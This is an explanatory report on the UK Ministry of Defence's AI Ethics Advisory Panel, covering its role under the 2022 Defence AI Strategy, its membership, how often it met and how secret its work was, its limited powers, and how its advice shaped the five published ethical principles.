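# The UK Ministry of Defence's AI Ethics Advisory Panel and the 2022 Defence AI Strategy

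## What the 2022 strategy says about ethical oversight

The AI Ethics Advisory Panel is a group of outside experts and senior officials that advises the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) on the ethics of military artificial intelligence. The MOD is the government department that runs the British armed forces, and its documents use "Defence" to mean the whole organisation, including civil servants and soldiers. The MOD convened the panel in March 2021 and made it public on 15 June 2022, when it launched its *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) at the AI Summit in London. The strategy sets out, in more than sixty pages, how the armed forces should develop, buy and use AI. The MOD also released a thirteen-page policy statement, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which contains five ethical principles and a one-page description of the panel.

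The Ministry of Defence (MOD) defines AI as a family of general-purpose technologies that let machines do tasks that once required human or animal intelligence, especially when the machines learn how from data. This definition is broad, so ethical oversight has to cover office software as well as weapons. In 2022 the MOD had over 200 AI-related research and development programmes under way, on subjects ranging from swarming drones to talent management. In 2021, on an exercise in Estonia, soldiers of the 20th Armoured Infantry Brigade tried out a machine-learning tool that processed data on terrain and surroundings to speed up planning. The MOD counts this as the first use of AI on a British Army operation.

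### Aims, and the place of ethics among them

The MOD wants to become the world's "most effective, efficient, trusted and influential Defence organisation for our size" in AI. It sets four objectives: make Defence "AI ready" by improving its skills, policies, data and computing; adopt AI "at pace and scale"; strengthen the British companies and universities that work on AI for defence and security; and shape AI's development worldwide to promote security, stability and democratic values.

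The strategy discusses ethics mainly under the word "trusted", partly for commercial reasons. Private firms have most of the talent and investment in AI, and some are wary of military work. Laurence Lee was then Second Permanent Secretary, the MOD's second most senior civil servant, and was in charge of AI ethics policy. On launch day, Lee warned in *Artificial Intelligence for Our Defence and Security* (2022) that the ministry's efforts would fail if the AI sector did not want to work with it, and presented the ethics policy as a way to earn the sector's trust.

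The MOD values speed as much as ethical safeguards. In a passage on international norms, it rules out a "race to the bottom" in which states pursue capability without safeguards. A few paragraphs later, it says its "immediate challenge" is to ensure that ethical issues, and the policies and processes around them, "do not impede" the legitimate and responsible development of AI. The MOD believes the two aims support each other, because teams with clear rules will try bolder things, but a sceptic could read the "do not impede" wording as putting ethics second.

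The companion policy compares AI to electricity. Engineers planning a large electrical system manage its hazards through design, manufacture, use and disposal, rather than first debating whether electricity makes the system irresponsible. The Ministry of Defence wants to treat AI the same way. It would explore ambitious ideas first and rely on organisation-wide processes to make them safe, because limits set early could be arbitrary and soon out of date. The safeguards would then depend heavily on who runs those processes and who can stop a project.

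### Law, safety and five principles

The MOD makes three promises about responsible use. It will comply with its national and international legal obligations. It will apply its existing safety and regulatory regimes to AI, and where it has exemptions from British safety law, it will aim for results at least as good as the law requires, so far as practicable. And it will follow ethical principles that it drew up with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body for the responsible use of data and AI. The Ministry of Defence applies the principles to every use of AI "from battlespace to back office":

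- **Human-centricity:** teams must assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including the targets of military action, throughout its life.
- **Responsibility:** identifiable humans must answer for what a system does, and the means by which they control it must be clear.
- **Understanding:** the relevant people must understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role, and designers must build in ways to make that possible.
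- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible must act in advance to reduce the risk of unexpected or unintended bias and harm.
- **Reliability:** systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

These principles supplement the law. They also leave much to judgement, especially with weapons. The MOD does not rule out putting AI in weapons, but it insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in any that identify, select and attack targets. A person could supervise the weapon in real time or set its operating limits beforehand. The policy gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, where the defences may have to open fire faster than a human could react. The appropriate form of involvement has to be decided case by case. The strategy is firmer on nuclear weapons, and commits to human political control of Britain's arsenal at all times, however the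 MOD uses AI in its strategic systems.

### Who does what

"There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence," the Ministry of Defence states in the strategy's overview. At the most senior level, the Second Permanent Secretary and the Vice Chief of the Defence Staff, the deputy to the professional head of the armed forces, oversee AI activity across the organisation. They own the implementation plan and co-chair the Defence Technology and Innovation Board, which also serves as the strategy's implementation board and reviews progress every year. The board was also to oversee a refresh of the strategy after two years, but the UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) show that officials were still discussing the need for one in December 2025.

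The Defence AI and Autonomy Unit (DAU), which the MOD created in 2018 to help it adopt these technologies, writes the policy frameworks on the Second Permanent Secretary's behalf. According to the strategy, these frameworks cover subjects such as ethical approaches, risk thresholds (how much risk from an AI system is tolerable in general) and cross-cutting issues.

The Defence AI Centre (DAIC) provides technical leadership and, jointly with the DAU, manages the overall coherence of AI work. Strategic Command, the headquarters for capabilities that the services share, is responsible for making AI work together across land, sea, air, space and cyber. Individual organisations, such as the Army and the Navy, do most of the building and buying through their own budgets and equipment programmes. The MOD gave them six months to respond formally to the strategy. The companion policy also requires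 each of the main budget-holding organisations to have an officer accountable for putting AI ethics into practice.

The DAIC was the newest of these bodies. It brings together staff expertise from Defence Digital, the MOD's information technology arm; the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), its research agency; and the Future Capability Group of Defence Equipment and Support, its procurement organisation. The Ministry of Defence gives it three functions:

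- to champion the development and use of AI across Defence
- to enable and coordinate the rapid development, delivery and scaling of AI projects
- to provide common digital and data services, and access to expertise, for the rest of the organisation

The DAIC influences safety and ethics through the documents it writes rather than through ethical oversight. Its AI Technical Strategy will collect the technical standards, tools, platforms and assurance requirements that Defence AI projects must follow. Its Practitioner's Handbook gives practical guidance to leaders deciding whether to use AI, development teams looking for support, and procurement staff dealing with suppliers. Because the DAIC exists to promote AI, it may be less strict than another body would be when it sets out how AI projects should prove themselves.

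The strategy calls for a framework to test, assure, certify and regulate AI systems, and makes the MOD's Head Office, the DAIC, Defence Equipment and Support, and the Defence Safety Authority jointly responsible for it. The MOD admits that AI is harder to test than ordinary software, since even specialists can struggle to explain why a system reached a particular decision. Its approach follows a rule also used for other dangerous equipment, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practical". Testing is to continue throughout a system's life, in case the system keeps learning once in use. The strategy also calls for delivery at the "pace of relevance", which for some algorithms means hours. Nobody had yet shown how to combine that speed with thorough testing, and the strategy presents the framework as work still to be done.

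The strategy is inconsistent about whether the DAIC was already running. Section 2.2.3 dates the centre's initial operating capability, the military term for a first usable version, to April 2022, but section 6.1 lists delivering the DAIC "as an Initial Operating Capability" among the immediate priorities. The inconsistency is most likely left over from an earlier draft. The companion policy's governance page has a similar slip, referring to the "Defence AI Strategy 2021". The April date is probably more reliable because it is more specific.

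### One mention of the panel

The strategy's chapters mention the panel once, in section 4.2, which is about winning over industry and academia. In that section, the Ministry of Defence (MOD) promises to be transparent about its uses of AI, "encouraging scrutiny and challenge through our AI Ethics Advisory Panel and other fora". The aim is to assure outsiders that the MOD will use AI responsibly and lawfully, so the panel seems here to be part of the MOD's effort to reassure nervous partners. In the same list, the MOD promises individual developers at partner companies ways to raise concerns.

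The panel is absent from the parts of the strategy where a reader would expect an oversight body. In section 1.3.1, on responsible use, the Defence AI Strategy credits the CDEI with helping on the principles but does not mention the panel. The section on testing and assurance gives the panel no part in the new framework. Chapter 6, on leadership and governance, gives it no task, such as reviewing the implementation plan, contributing to the annual stocktake or reporting to the board. The Ministry of Defence's PDF edition of the strategy adds a one-page diagram of AI governance as Annex A, but the duties are in the written chapters.

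The companion policy covers much of what the strategy leaves out. Under the policy, the Second Permanent Secretary is in charge of AI policy, including the ethical framework, while the DAU supports policy development and the panel advises. An annex describes the panel as an "informal advisory board" that has no formal decision-making powers but is responsible for scrutinising the Ministry of Defence's continuing approach to ethical AI. The CDEI, which helped to set up the panel, described it in the same terms in a blog post on launch day, *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), which now appears under the name of its successor, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit.

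The MOD later explained on its web page for the panel's papers, *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, that "informal" means the panel is not a formal board within the department's governance structures. That would explain why chapter 6, which covers formal structures, does not mention it. It also means that the panel's influence depends on one senior official's willingness to listen, because neither document requires anyone else to wait for its view.

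### Bodies that can do more than advise

Other parts of the system have stronger powers. The Defence Safety Authority sets and enforces regulations on health, safety and environmental protection across the armed forces, and project teams cannot ignore its advice when they disagree with it. It also gives the MOD independent assurance, and its accident investigation branch can investigate accidents that involve AI.

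Weapons also undergo a legal review under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The article requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers test the weapon against the protocol and other applicable law, including the rules of international humanitarian law on distinction, necessity, humanity and proportionality. Among other things, these rules require forces to tell combatants from civilians and to avoid civilian harm that would be excessive for the military gain. The Ministry of Defence accepts that using a weapon that fails these tests would breach international law, so an adverse legal review carries more weight than an adverse opinion from the ethics panel.

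When the policy appeared, the panel had played no part in the MOD's policy on AI safety or on lethal autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that could select and attack targets without appropriate human involvement. The panel dealt with the ethical principles and how to put them into practice, and neither document names an outside body with the power to enforce those principles. The nearest thing to a veto belongs to the "duty holder", the person formally responsible for a system's risks. Under the principle of responsibility, duty holders should refuse a system unless they are satisfied that they can control it to a degree that matches the risk. This is a real power, but duty holders are part of the organisation that wants to use the system.

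### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's response

A week after the launch, researchers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and two other research centres published a response, *The UK Defence AI Strategy*. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues had commented on drafts of the strategy and were already working with the MOD on managing AI risk. They welcomed much of the strategy, especially its commitment to consider "extreme and even existential risks". But they doubted that existing safety regimes could cope with modern AI, and questioned the strategy's constant emphasis on pace, since building trustworthy systems might call for patience.

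The researchers also wanted the MOD to lay out some considerations and red lines in advance, although it is reluctant to set limits early. The MOD already had a few red lines, on nuclear weapons and on weapons without human involvement, which narrows the disagreement. The researchers were asking for a clearer account of when the risks of using AI would outweigh the benefits, so that decisions would be consistent across projects. The MOD's case-by-case method adapts more easily to new technology, but it gives outsiders fewer commitments to hold the department to.

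Whittlestone and colleagues recommended the "three lines" model from private-sector risk management, which separates the people who own and manage a risk, those who oversee them, and those who provide independent assurance. Applied loosely to the MOD, the model has project teams and their commands owning the risks, Head Office and the DAU overseeing them, and the Defence Safety Authority providing independent assurance on safety. Ethics had almost no independent assurance, and the researchers suggested building on the panel and the work with the CDEI to create clearer external accountability for it. The panel would have needed more than new terms of reference to provide that assurance, because the MOD chose its members and its chair was the official whose policy it was scrutinising.

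Their other proposal was a separate advisory panel on extreme risks from military AI, with experts in catastrophic risk and policy foresight. They argued that identifying these risks may take different expertise from managing everyday ones, and offered to help. This was a sensible point, since the ethics panel was recruited for its knowledge of AI development, ethics and international law, although the authors' own field stood to gain from the proposal. It is unclear whether the MOD replied. The closest later development is the AI Expert Advisory Group planned in the UK Government's June 2026 announcement, *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline*. The group is to include technical, frontier, ethical and operational delivery experts, "building on the foundations" of the ethics panel. "Frontier" might cover extreme risks, but the announcement does not mention them.

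## Who sits on the panel and what it may do

The Ministry of Defence wrote short terms of reference for the panel before it first met. Drone Wars UK, a campaign group that opposes armed drones, dates them to 6 April 2020, almost a year before that meeting. The panel is to offer "expert advice, scrutiny and challenge" on every principle, policy and framework that bears on ethical AI in Defence, but it cannot take decisions. The Ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), a report on the officers who are responsible for AI ethics in each part of the organisation, gives the same description of the panel's purpose.

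Under the terms, the Permanent Secretary, the MOD's most senior civil servant, chairs the panel. The chair convenes the panel, leads the discussion and is responsible for advising ministers on AI ethics policy. Members have no direct route to ministers or Parliament, so ministers depend on the chair to pass on the panel's views.

As the panel's secretariat, the DAU briefs members, supplies the evidence for each session and keeps the minutes. It also writes the policies under discussion, so officials choose much of what the panel sees when it examines their drafts. Officials told members at the first meeting that they could add topics to the agenda. Members receive papers at least 48 hours before each meeting, and the MOD expects them to spend about two hours a quarter in meetings and to comment on drafts in between. Outside members may speak publicly about military AI in general terms, but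 they may not share the panel's papers without permission or reveal details of its discussions that the MOD has not released.

Annex B of *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* ties the panel, an "informal advisory board", more closely to one person by making it an adviser to the Second Permanent Secretary, who had taken over AI ethics policy by then. The panel had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) or AI safety, although its terms exclude neither subject. Officials seem not to have brought those policies to the panel.

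In practice, members discussed autonomous weapons. After the panel's discussion in October 2021, the DAU agreed to review what the coming policy statement would say about LAWS. Members debated the UN talks on LAWS in July 2022 and heard a presentation on AI in military targeting in December 2025. But the readable parts of the minutes show no official asking them to review the LAWS policy itself.

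### The members

The MOD invites every member, and the terms include no open application process or fixed length of service. In June 2022, ten of the panel's fifteen members were outsiders and five were officials.

Half of the outsiders were academics. Peter Lee of the University of Portsmouth and David Whetham of King's College London specialise in military ethics, and Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute works on the ethics of digital technology. Gopal Ramchurn ran a research hub on trustworthy autonomous systems from the University of Southampton. Dapo Akande directed an Oxford institute for ethics, law and armed conflict.

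Three members came from business. Nick Colosimo is an engineer at BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company. Darrell Jaya-Ratnam runs DIEM Analytics. Tabitha Goldstaub founded CognitionX and chaired the AI Council, which advised the government. Richard Moyes co-founded Article 36, a group that campaigns for tighter limits on weapons and is named after the treaty article on weapons reviews. Merel Ekelhof, a former UN researcher on military AI, held an exchange post at the US Department of Defense and attended in a personal capacity.

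The officials were Second Permanent Secretary Laurence Lee and the holders of four posts named in the terms of reference: the Chief Scientific Adviser, the Director General for Security Policy, the Director for Strategy, and the Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff for Military Strategy and Operations.

The panel has a reasonable spread of expertise, and Moyes's presence shows that the MOD did not invite only people who agreed with it. But it lacked people who would use the systems. Goldstaub raised this at the first meeting and asked for more military voices and end users (Ministry of Defence, *AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, 2021, minutes for 1 March). Lieutenant General Doug Chalmers, a panel member and then Deputy Chief of the Defence Staff, replied that end users should be more involved once the work moved from policy to implementation.

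The Ministry of Defence (2024) listed nine outsiders and six officials as members in January 2024. Akande had left, and no new outsider had joined. The one extra official was the deputy commander of Strategic Command, who is not really an end user. All six outside members at the December 2025 meeting had also attended the first one in March 2021. Their long service means they know the MOD's policies well, but the MOD chose them before ChatGPT existed. When it wanted to discuss AI agents in February 2025, it brought in a guest speaker, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, alongside Colosimo and a scientist from Dstl.

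### Why the members did not ask for more power

In July 2022, after the principles were published, the panel discussed its future role. The record of that meeting, the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2022), shows a broad consensus to carry on as a "community of expertise", though the MOD has redacted the alternative that members were considering. Members thought this would protect their independence and keep discussion open and flexible. They also noted that if the panel took on more formal policy-making powers, they would have to declare interests in companies with which they had links.

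Independence is a serious argument for giving the panel no formal powers, because an adviser without them can criticise a policy without sharing the blame for it. Peter Lee returned to this at the next meeting, in April 2023, arguing that the department should not hold members accountable for its own actions. He also wanted any annual report by the panel to include dissenting voices, which he said would make it more credible. The chair that day, Damian Parmenter, agreed that the panel should be an independent "critical friend", as the Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2023) minutes show. However, this arrangement allows the MOD to hear the panel's advice and not act on it.

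The argument about declarations is weaker, because the terms of reference already required members to disclose conflicts of interest before taking part in any meeting. Either members were not yet making full declarations, or they expected formal powers to bring stricter disclosure requirements.

### Eleven meetings in almost five years

The panel's meetings did not follow either of the schedules planned for them. At the first meeting, officials told members that the panel would meet often at first and then quarterly. The terms set a maximum of one formal meeting a quarter, with extra meetings if needed.

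| Meeting | Chair | Months since the previous meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2021 | Sir Stephen Lovegrove, Permanent Secretary | – |
| 26 March 2021 | Dominic Wilson, Director General for Security Policy (acting chair) | 1 |
| 7 October 2021 | Laurence Lee, Second Permanent Secretary | 6 |
| 5 July 2022 | Laurence Lee | 9 |
| 19 April 2023 | Damian Parmenter, a director general | 9½ |
| 15 September 2023 | Paul Lincoln, Second Permanent Secretary | 5 |
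| 25 January 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 4 |
| 24 May 2024 | Second Permanent Secretary | 4 |
| 26 September 2024 | Paul Lincoln | 4 |
| 19 February 2025 | Paul Lincoln | 5 |
| 3 December 2025 | Tim Dafforn, Chief Scientific Adviser (covering) | 9½ |

(In May 2024 the Second Permanent Secretary opens the meeting in the minutes, but Lincoln's name is missing from the attendance list.)

The panel had held eleven meetings by December 2025, compared with the twenty that a quarterly cycle would have produced. The Ministry of Defence's minutes of the second meeting, in March 2021, list the next for 5 July, but it took place in October. The October minutes list another for early in the new year, but it took place in July 2022. The ministry's web page describes the panel as meeting "several times a year". It has never met more than three times in a calendar year, and it met once in 2022.

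The meetings are also short. Of the five whose minutes give times, four lasted two hours and one lasted ninety minutes. If the others were similar, the panel has sat for roughly twenty hours, about half the time the terms allowed. Members do some work between meetings, such as commenting on drafts, but the amount is unknown.

Drone Wars UK took the first five meetings as a sign that senior officials were losing interest and handing the chair to subordinates. That was a fair interpretation in the summer of 2023, after two gaps of nine months or more and a meeting under Parmenter. It fits the next eighteen months less well, because Lincoln then took over and the panel met every four or five months. The pattern returned in 2025. Attendance by other senior officials had fallen even earlier, and no holder of the four named posts is listed among the attendees in September 2024 or February 2025.

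In December 2025 the members complained to the MOD that it could make more time for the panel, through more frequent meetings, if it wanted to engage credibly with these issues. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the secretariat agreed to draw up a plan for regular meetings, which officials had promised in March 2021.

### Questions from the House of Lords

The closest public scrutiny of the panel came from a House of Lords committee on AI in weapon systems, which began work in January 2023. When Taddeo gave evidence that spring, Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary, asked her how people became members of the panel, whether anyone had asked about their interests, and whether the MOD was funding any of the academics' research. He could find nothing about what the panel had discussed. Taddeo replied that these were "very good questions, which the MoD should address". Drone Wars UK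 reproduces the exchange in *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*.

### Secrecy

The terms ruled out publishing the minutes, although people could request them under the Freedom of Information Act. In October 2021, more than seven months after the panel first met, its existence was still not public, and members stressed that the MOD should be open about their role and publish their names. The MOD published their names in June 2022. Taddeo told the Lords that members raised the transparency of the panel's processes, notes and records "whenever we meet".

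In 2023, Drone Wars UK used a freedom of information request to obtain the panel's terms of reference and the records of its first five meetings, which it published that summer. It pointed out that the secrecy was at odds with the MOD's own ethical principles, which commit it to making its processes for ensuring good outcomes "as transparent as possible". At the panel's next meeting, in September 2023, the MOD agreed to publish future minutes and work towards a transparency report, according to the ministry's minutes. Lincoln remarked at that meeting on the growing interest in the panel's work and mentioned the Lords inquiry, so outside pressure probably helped.

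The Lords committee's December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, recommended that the MOD make the panel's advice more transparent. The MOD had claimed that transparency and challenge were central to its approach, but the committee had "not found this yet to be the case", as quoted in Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023). Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) describes the committee's members as coming entirely from the country's political and security establishment and calls their conclusions "hardly radical".

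The MOD had already answered part of the criticism. In a letter to the committee, published in November 2023, it said it was exploring whether to publish the panel's terms, membership and minutes, and perhaps an annual transparency report. When the panel discussed the Lords report in January 2024, members found the attention to transparency helpful and urged the MOD to publish as much as it could, according to *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (Ministry of Defence, 2024). By May 2024 the earlier minutes were public, and the MOD has continued to release new ones. However, it has not updated the terms of reference on the government's website, which still rule out publishing minutes.

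The early minutes often identify speakers by name or initials, but the MOD has blacked out important passages, including almost all of two presentations on how to implement the principles in the April 2023 minutes. Since September 2023 the minutes have had no obvious redactions, but they rarely attribute comments to anyone. For example, the May 2024 minutes record a warning against turning risk assessments into a box-ticking exercise, but readers cannot tell whether it came from an official or from one of the officials' critics on the panel. The web page's summary of its contents lists the terms of reference, membership and minutes, but not the transparency report.

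### Independence

An official has chaired every meeting, and Drone Wars UK objects that the people who decide on ethics are also "responsible for winning battles". By contrast, the responsible AI panel that the Government Digital Service (GDS) convened in March 2026 has an independent chair and fourteen external members, and ministers and senior officials attend. That panel deals with civilian services, which makes openness easier, but the need for security clearance would not prevent the MOD from appointing an outside chair.

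Some members also do paid work for the MOD. Taddeo receives research funding from Dstl, and in April 2023 she presented to the panel a Dstl-commissioned method for interpreting the ethical principles. In 2024 a King's College London team under Whetham won a Dstl contract to build an AI ethics training tool, which he presented to the panel that September. In both cases, panel members were commenting on a colleague's paid work for the organisation that the panel exists to scrutinise.

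Several facts weigh against the concern about panel members' funding from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD). The MOD disclosed the training contract in the minutes and noted that Whetham's team had won it in open competition, and the 2022 membership list includes Taddeo's Dstl fellowship. Few people know both AI ethics and military practice, and many of them will have worked with the MOD at some point. Despite her funding, Taddeo criticised the panel in her evidence to the Lords, more sharply than any other member has in public.

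Disclosure should therefore be the main safeguard, but the MOD has handled it poorly. In the terms, it promised to publish members' conflicts of interest alongside other information about the panel. The Ministry of Defence's May 2024 minutes show that, more than three years after the first meeting, the DAU was still planning to contact members to compile them. The minutes of the next three meetings do not mention the subject, and in August 2026 the panel's web page did not mention a register of interests. The MOD appears never to have published one. Under the terms, the MOD's own Permanent Secretary also decides whether a conflict should exclude someone from the panel.

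### A narrow remit

Taddeo told the Lords that the panel was "a good effort in the right direction" but that she hoped nobody would think it sufficient. She said members had so far mostly received drafts and given feedback, and that in an hour and a half a room full of well-prepared experts "did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. She wanted a separate board, "a panel with a stick", that could veto or review operations and would meet high standards of transparency and accountability. This fits with the consensus of July 2022, because the existing panel could stay informal while the new board vetoed or reviewed operations.

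She also explained why advice on principles was not enough. The principles are very general, like those of a constitution, and they can conflict. Practitioners applying them on their own might turn them into simple operational measures and miss the need to weigh one against another in a particular case.

In January 2024 Chris Moore-Bick, the MOD official in charge of defence science and technology policy, told the panel that Taddeo's paper set out a "useful vision" for an ethics board with greater decision-making powers. Such a board could decide how far a system may fall short of the ethical requirements, depending on how much risk its use carries. Moore-Bick said that officials were considering the paper's lessons, and offered the panel more case studies and a chance to advise on the Defence AI Centre's work. Members agreed that this would be useful. The later minutes record no decision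 to create the board.

In February 2024, the UK Government's *Government response to the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee* (2024) welcomed the committee's report, but ministers offered to review the panel rather than give it new powers. In a Lords debate on 19 April 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2024), one peer was glad that the government was reviewing the panel's role, including the recommendation on transparency. The MOD acted on transparency but did not change the panel's formal powers.

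### Who chairs the panel now

It is unclear who chairs the panel, or whether it still meets. Lincoln last chaired it in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence (MOD). In December 2025 Dafforn was covering for the Director General for Transformation, and the head of the DAU told members that the MOD had reorganised and not yet confirmed a future chair. That suggests the job was moving away from the Second Permanent Secretary. In August 2026 the panel's web page still listed the Second Permanent Secretary as chair, but the page may be out of date.

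The AI Expert Advisory Group, which the UK Government announced in June 2026, may have replaced the panel. Drone Wars UK reports that the MOD "has replaced" the panel with the new group in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*, an article from later that year. In its announcement, however, the government promised to establish the group on the panel's foundations but did not state that the panel would close.

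## How the panel's advice compares with the published principles

Officials had drafted five principles before the panel first met. On 1 March 2021 Chris Moore-Bick told members that the DAU had a set ready and that the MOD would publish it within months. The panel's task was to criticise that draft. Members discussed one version that day and a revised one on 26 March, then sent further comments in writing. The MOD published the final text in June 2022.

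### The consultation

Work on the principles grew out of a 2018 government review of national security, which identified AI and autonomy as a major strategic issue for Defence. The CDEI helped the MOD consult experts, including people critical of defence. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit, the CDEI also ran workshops in which academics, companies and defence staff invented scenarios for military AI and discussed how the government should respond. The CDEI and the MOD then tested the principles against hypothetical uses of AI and the typical life of a system, from design to disposal.

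The MOD's figures for the consultation differ slightly. In March 2021 Moore-Bick told the panel that over 120 people from over 80 organisations had taken part over more than a year. In the published policy, the MOD cites "over 100 expert stakeholders" and 18 months. Both counts could be true, but one would expect the later one to be higher. A consultation already more than a year old in March 2021 would have reached 18 months by that September, shortly before the MOD first planned to publish. Officials may have written the passage then and never updated it.

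The MOD promised more detail in a joint report with the CDEI, due in 2022. The report seems never to have been published, so outsiders cannot check what the other experts recommended.

### From draft to final text

The MOD has not published the drafts either, but its minutes of the first meeting name each draft principle and identify most speakers by their initials. Readers can therefore compare much of the advice with the final wording.

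| Draft principle | Members' main advice | Published principle |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity | Avoid overlap with humanitarian law; mention military necessity | Human-Centricity: new name, military necessity mentioned |
| Accountability | Distinguish it from responsibility; treat control separately | Responsibility: distinction made, control not separated |
| Explainability and Understanding | Describe the levels needed for different uses | Understanding: levels depend on role and system, with few specifics |
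| Bias and Harm Mitigation | Widen "harm"; put less stress on bias | Same name: a wider range of harms, bias still prominent |
| Reliability | Leave out trust | Same name: trust is not a requirement |

The principle of humanity drew the most criticism. Taddeo pointed out that nobody would dispute that military AI should be humane, and thought the principle could distract from the many other uses of AI. Moyes and Jaya-Ratnam found it unclear and too close to international humanitarian law, which has its own principle of humanity. Ekelhof wanted it to include military necessity but avoid the language of humanitarian law, which is hard to do because necessity is also one of that law's core principles.

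The revised draft mentioned military necessity. The Ministry of Defence's minutes show that on 26 March members discussed whether to reword these references so that readers would not confuse the ethical principles with legal ones. In the final version, effects on people should prioritise human life and wellbeing "while taking account of military necessity". The draft still used the name "Humanity" on 26 March, and this was later changed to "Human-Centricity".

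In discussing people and harm at that meeting, members also considered broadening the principle to cover environmental damage and effects other than physical force. The published version mentions environmental impacts. Members also asked whether there could be an ethical obligation to develop some kinds of AI. The MOD made the weaker claim that there may be "a strong ethical case" for a system that would do demonstrable good.

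Taddeo argued that accountability differs from responsibility and that moral responsibility should underpin it. The MOD adopted this order in the final text, where humans are responsible because they are "unique moral agents" and clear responsibility makes accountability possible.

The advice on control had less effect. Moyes wanted to separate control from accountability, and Ekelhof agreed that each deserved its own principle. The minutes also record a suggestion that "meaningful control" was complex enough to need a principle of its own. The MOD kept control inside the second principle. One possible reason is that the list was meant to cover office software as well as missiles, and Ekelhof had warned that control might not be a relevant concept outside weapons, since other tools already involve a great deal of automation. A separate principle on control could have fitted badly in such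 a list.

The DAU asked the panel whether "explainability" or "understanding" would set the higher bar for the third principle. The readable minutes contain no answer, because the MOD blacked out Colosimo's comment and the only other comment, from Moyes, was on a different point. The final text suggests why officials chose "understanding". In it, the MOD concedes that some machine-learning systems are "difficult to fully explain" and instead requires that it be able to audit either the system or its outputs. Explainability would have been a harder test for such systems to pass.

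Moyes had asked for more detail on what level of understanding would be right for different uses. The published principle lists things people may need to know, such as a system's limits and how it might fail, but does not match them to particular uses.

He also found the fourth principle's idea of harm too narrow. The final text covers harms from loss of privacy to unintended military damage, but excludes those "already accepted under existing ethical and legal frameworks", and therefore the harm that armed forces lawfully intend. Ramchurn thought the draft overemphasised bias, since discriminatory results often come from poor data management or training. The final text refers to managing datasets carefully, but still describes discrimination as "of particular concern".

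Officials asked whether the reliability principle should also mention safety or trust. Jaya-Ratnam advised against trust because it is difficult to measure and demonstrate. The published principle is consistent with that advice, since it treats trust as something staff can build by understanding a system. The MOD also left out safety, although the CDEI's launch-day summary refers to systems being "demonstrably safe, reliable, robust and secure". The CDEI may have worked from a different draft. Colosimo wanted the principles to set out how much risk of failure Defence should accept when it had a compelling need for a system. The final text refers to "acceptable performance parameters" without defining what is acceptable.

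Some advice concerned the principles as a whole. Ekelhof asked the MOD to cover every stage of a system's life and to explain that the principles applied to fields such as healthcare and logistics, so that autonomous weapons would not dominate the debate. The MOD did the first and made clear that the principles applied broadly. It did less to meet Moyes's request to show which principles referred to weapons. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, the panel's chair and, as Permanent Secretary, the MOD's most senior civil servant, backed Moyes and asked for a "clear taxonomy" of systems that produce physical effects. The principles contain no such taxonomy, though the policy discusses weapons separately.

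### How much of this was the panel's doing

The best evidence of the panel's influence is in the MOD's own minutes. The DAU presented the second draft as "based on the panel's previous feedback", and in October 2021 it told members that their written responses had led to "minor wording changes". The order of events also suggests influence on military necessity, because Ekelhof asked for it at one meeting and members were discussing how to phrase it at the next.

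Taddeo gave a similar account to the House of Lords inquiry into military AI (Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee, 2023). She said that her own feedback had been very specific, for example on the choice of words, and that the MOD had taken the panel's comments "very seriously". She is credible on this point because she freely criticised the panel's limits in the same session.

Other matches are weaker evidence of the panel's influence. The CDEI's research had also concluded that an ethical framework should cover a system's whole life, so the MOD might have included this without Ekelhof. Officials had asked whether the fourth principle was too narrow before Moyes said that it was. The redactions may also hide advice that the MOD took or ignored. For example, the MOD blacked out two of the eight points in the discussion of the second draft.

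The panel seems to have influenced mostly the wording of the principles. Their number and order did not change between the panel's first meeting and publication, and the proposals on control and on a taxonomy of weapons, which would have altered the structure, failed. The UK Ministry of Defence claims on its web page for the panel that members' expertise "underpinned" the development of the principles. That is too strong, because a complete draft already existed when the panel first met. The companion policy's description of "scrutiny and advice on the crafting" of the principles is closer to what the minutes record.

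Drone Wars UK's *Military AI* (2023) harshly criticises the MOD's slow progress but describes the panel's comments on the draft as constructive and broadly what the campaign group would have wanted.

Members also discussed how the principles might limit the MOD's freedom to act, an agenda item that Dominic Wilson, the acting chair, added on 26 March. They talked about systems that could work at different levels of autonomy in different contexts, and distinguished the "hard ethics" behind the law from the "soft ethics" behind norms and everyday decisions. The MOD has redacted the other half of that discussion. Ekelhof had complained at the first meeting that the draft presented ethics as a burden. In the final policy the MOD promises to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, though she and the officials may have wanted this wording for different reasons.

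### October 2021 and the delay

By the third meeting, on 7 October 2021, the principles were nearly finished. Laurence Lee, the new chair, had shared them with the military chiefs, and the DAU planned to publish the policy in the week of 18 October and the strategy by the end of the year. The DAU agreed to name the panellists and promised to review the policy's material on lethal autonomous weapons, which became a one-page annex. The Ministry of Defence's minutes do not show what members thought of the earlier version, because part of the discussion is redacted.

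Most of the meeting was about how to apply the principles. Members wanted the MOD to check that existing AI projects were following them, and discussed how much ethical auditing Defence needed. They also debated whether Head Office should lead or let development teams set up their own practices. Their boldest idea was an independent board to provide assurance inside Defence, which would have filled a gap that Whittlestone and colleagues identified after the launch. The minutes record it as a question for discussion, not a recommendation, and the published policy does not include such a board.

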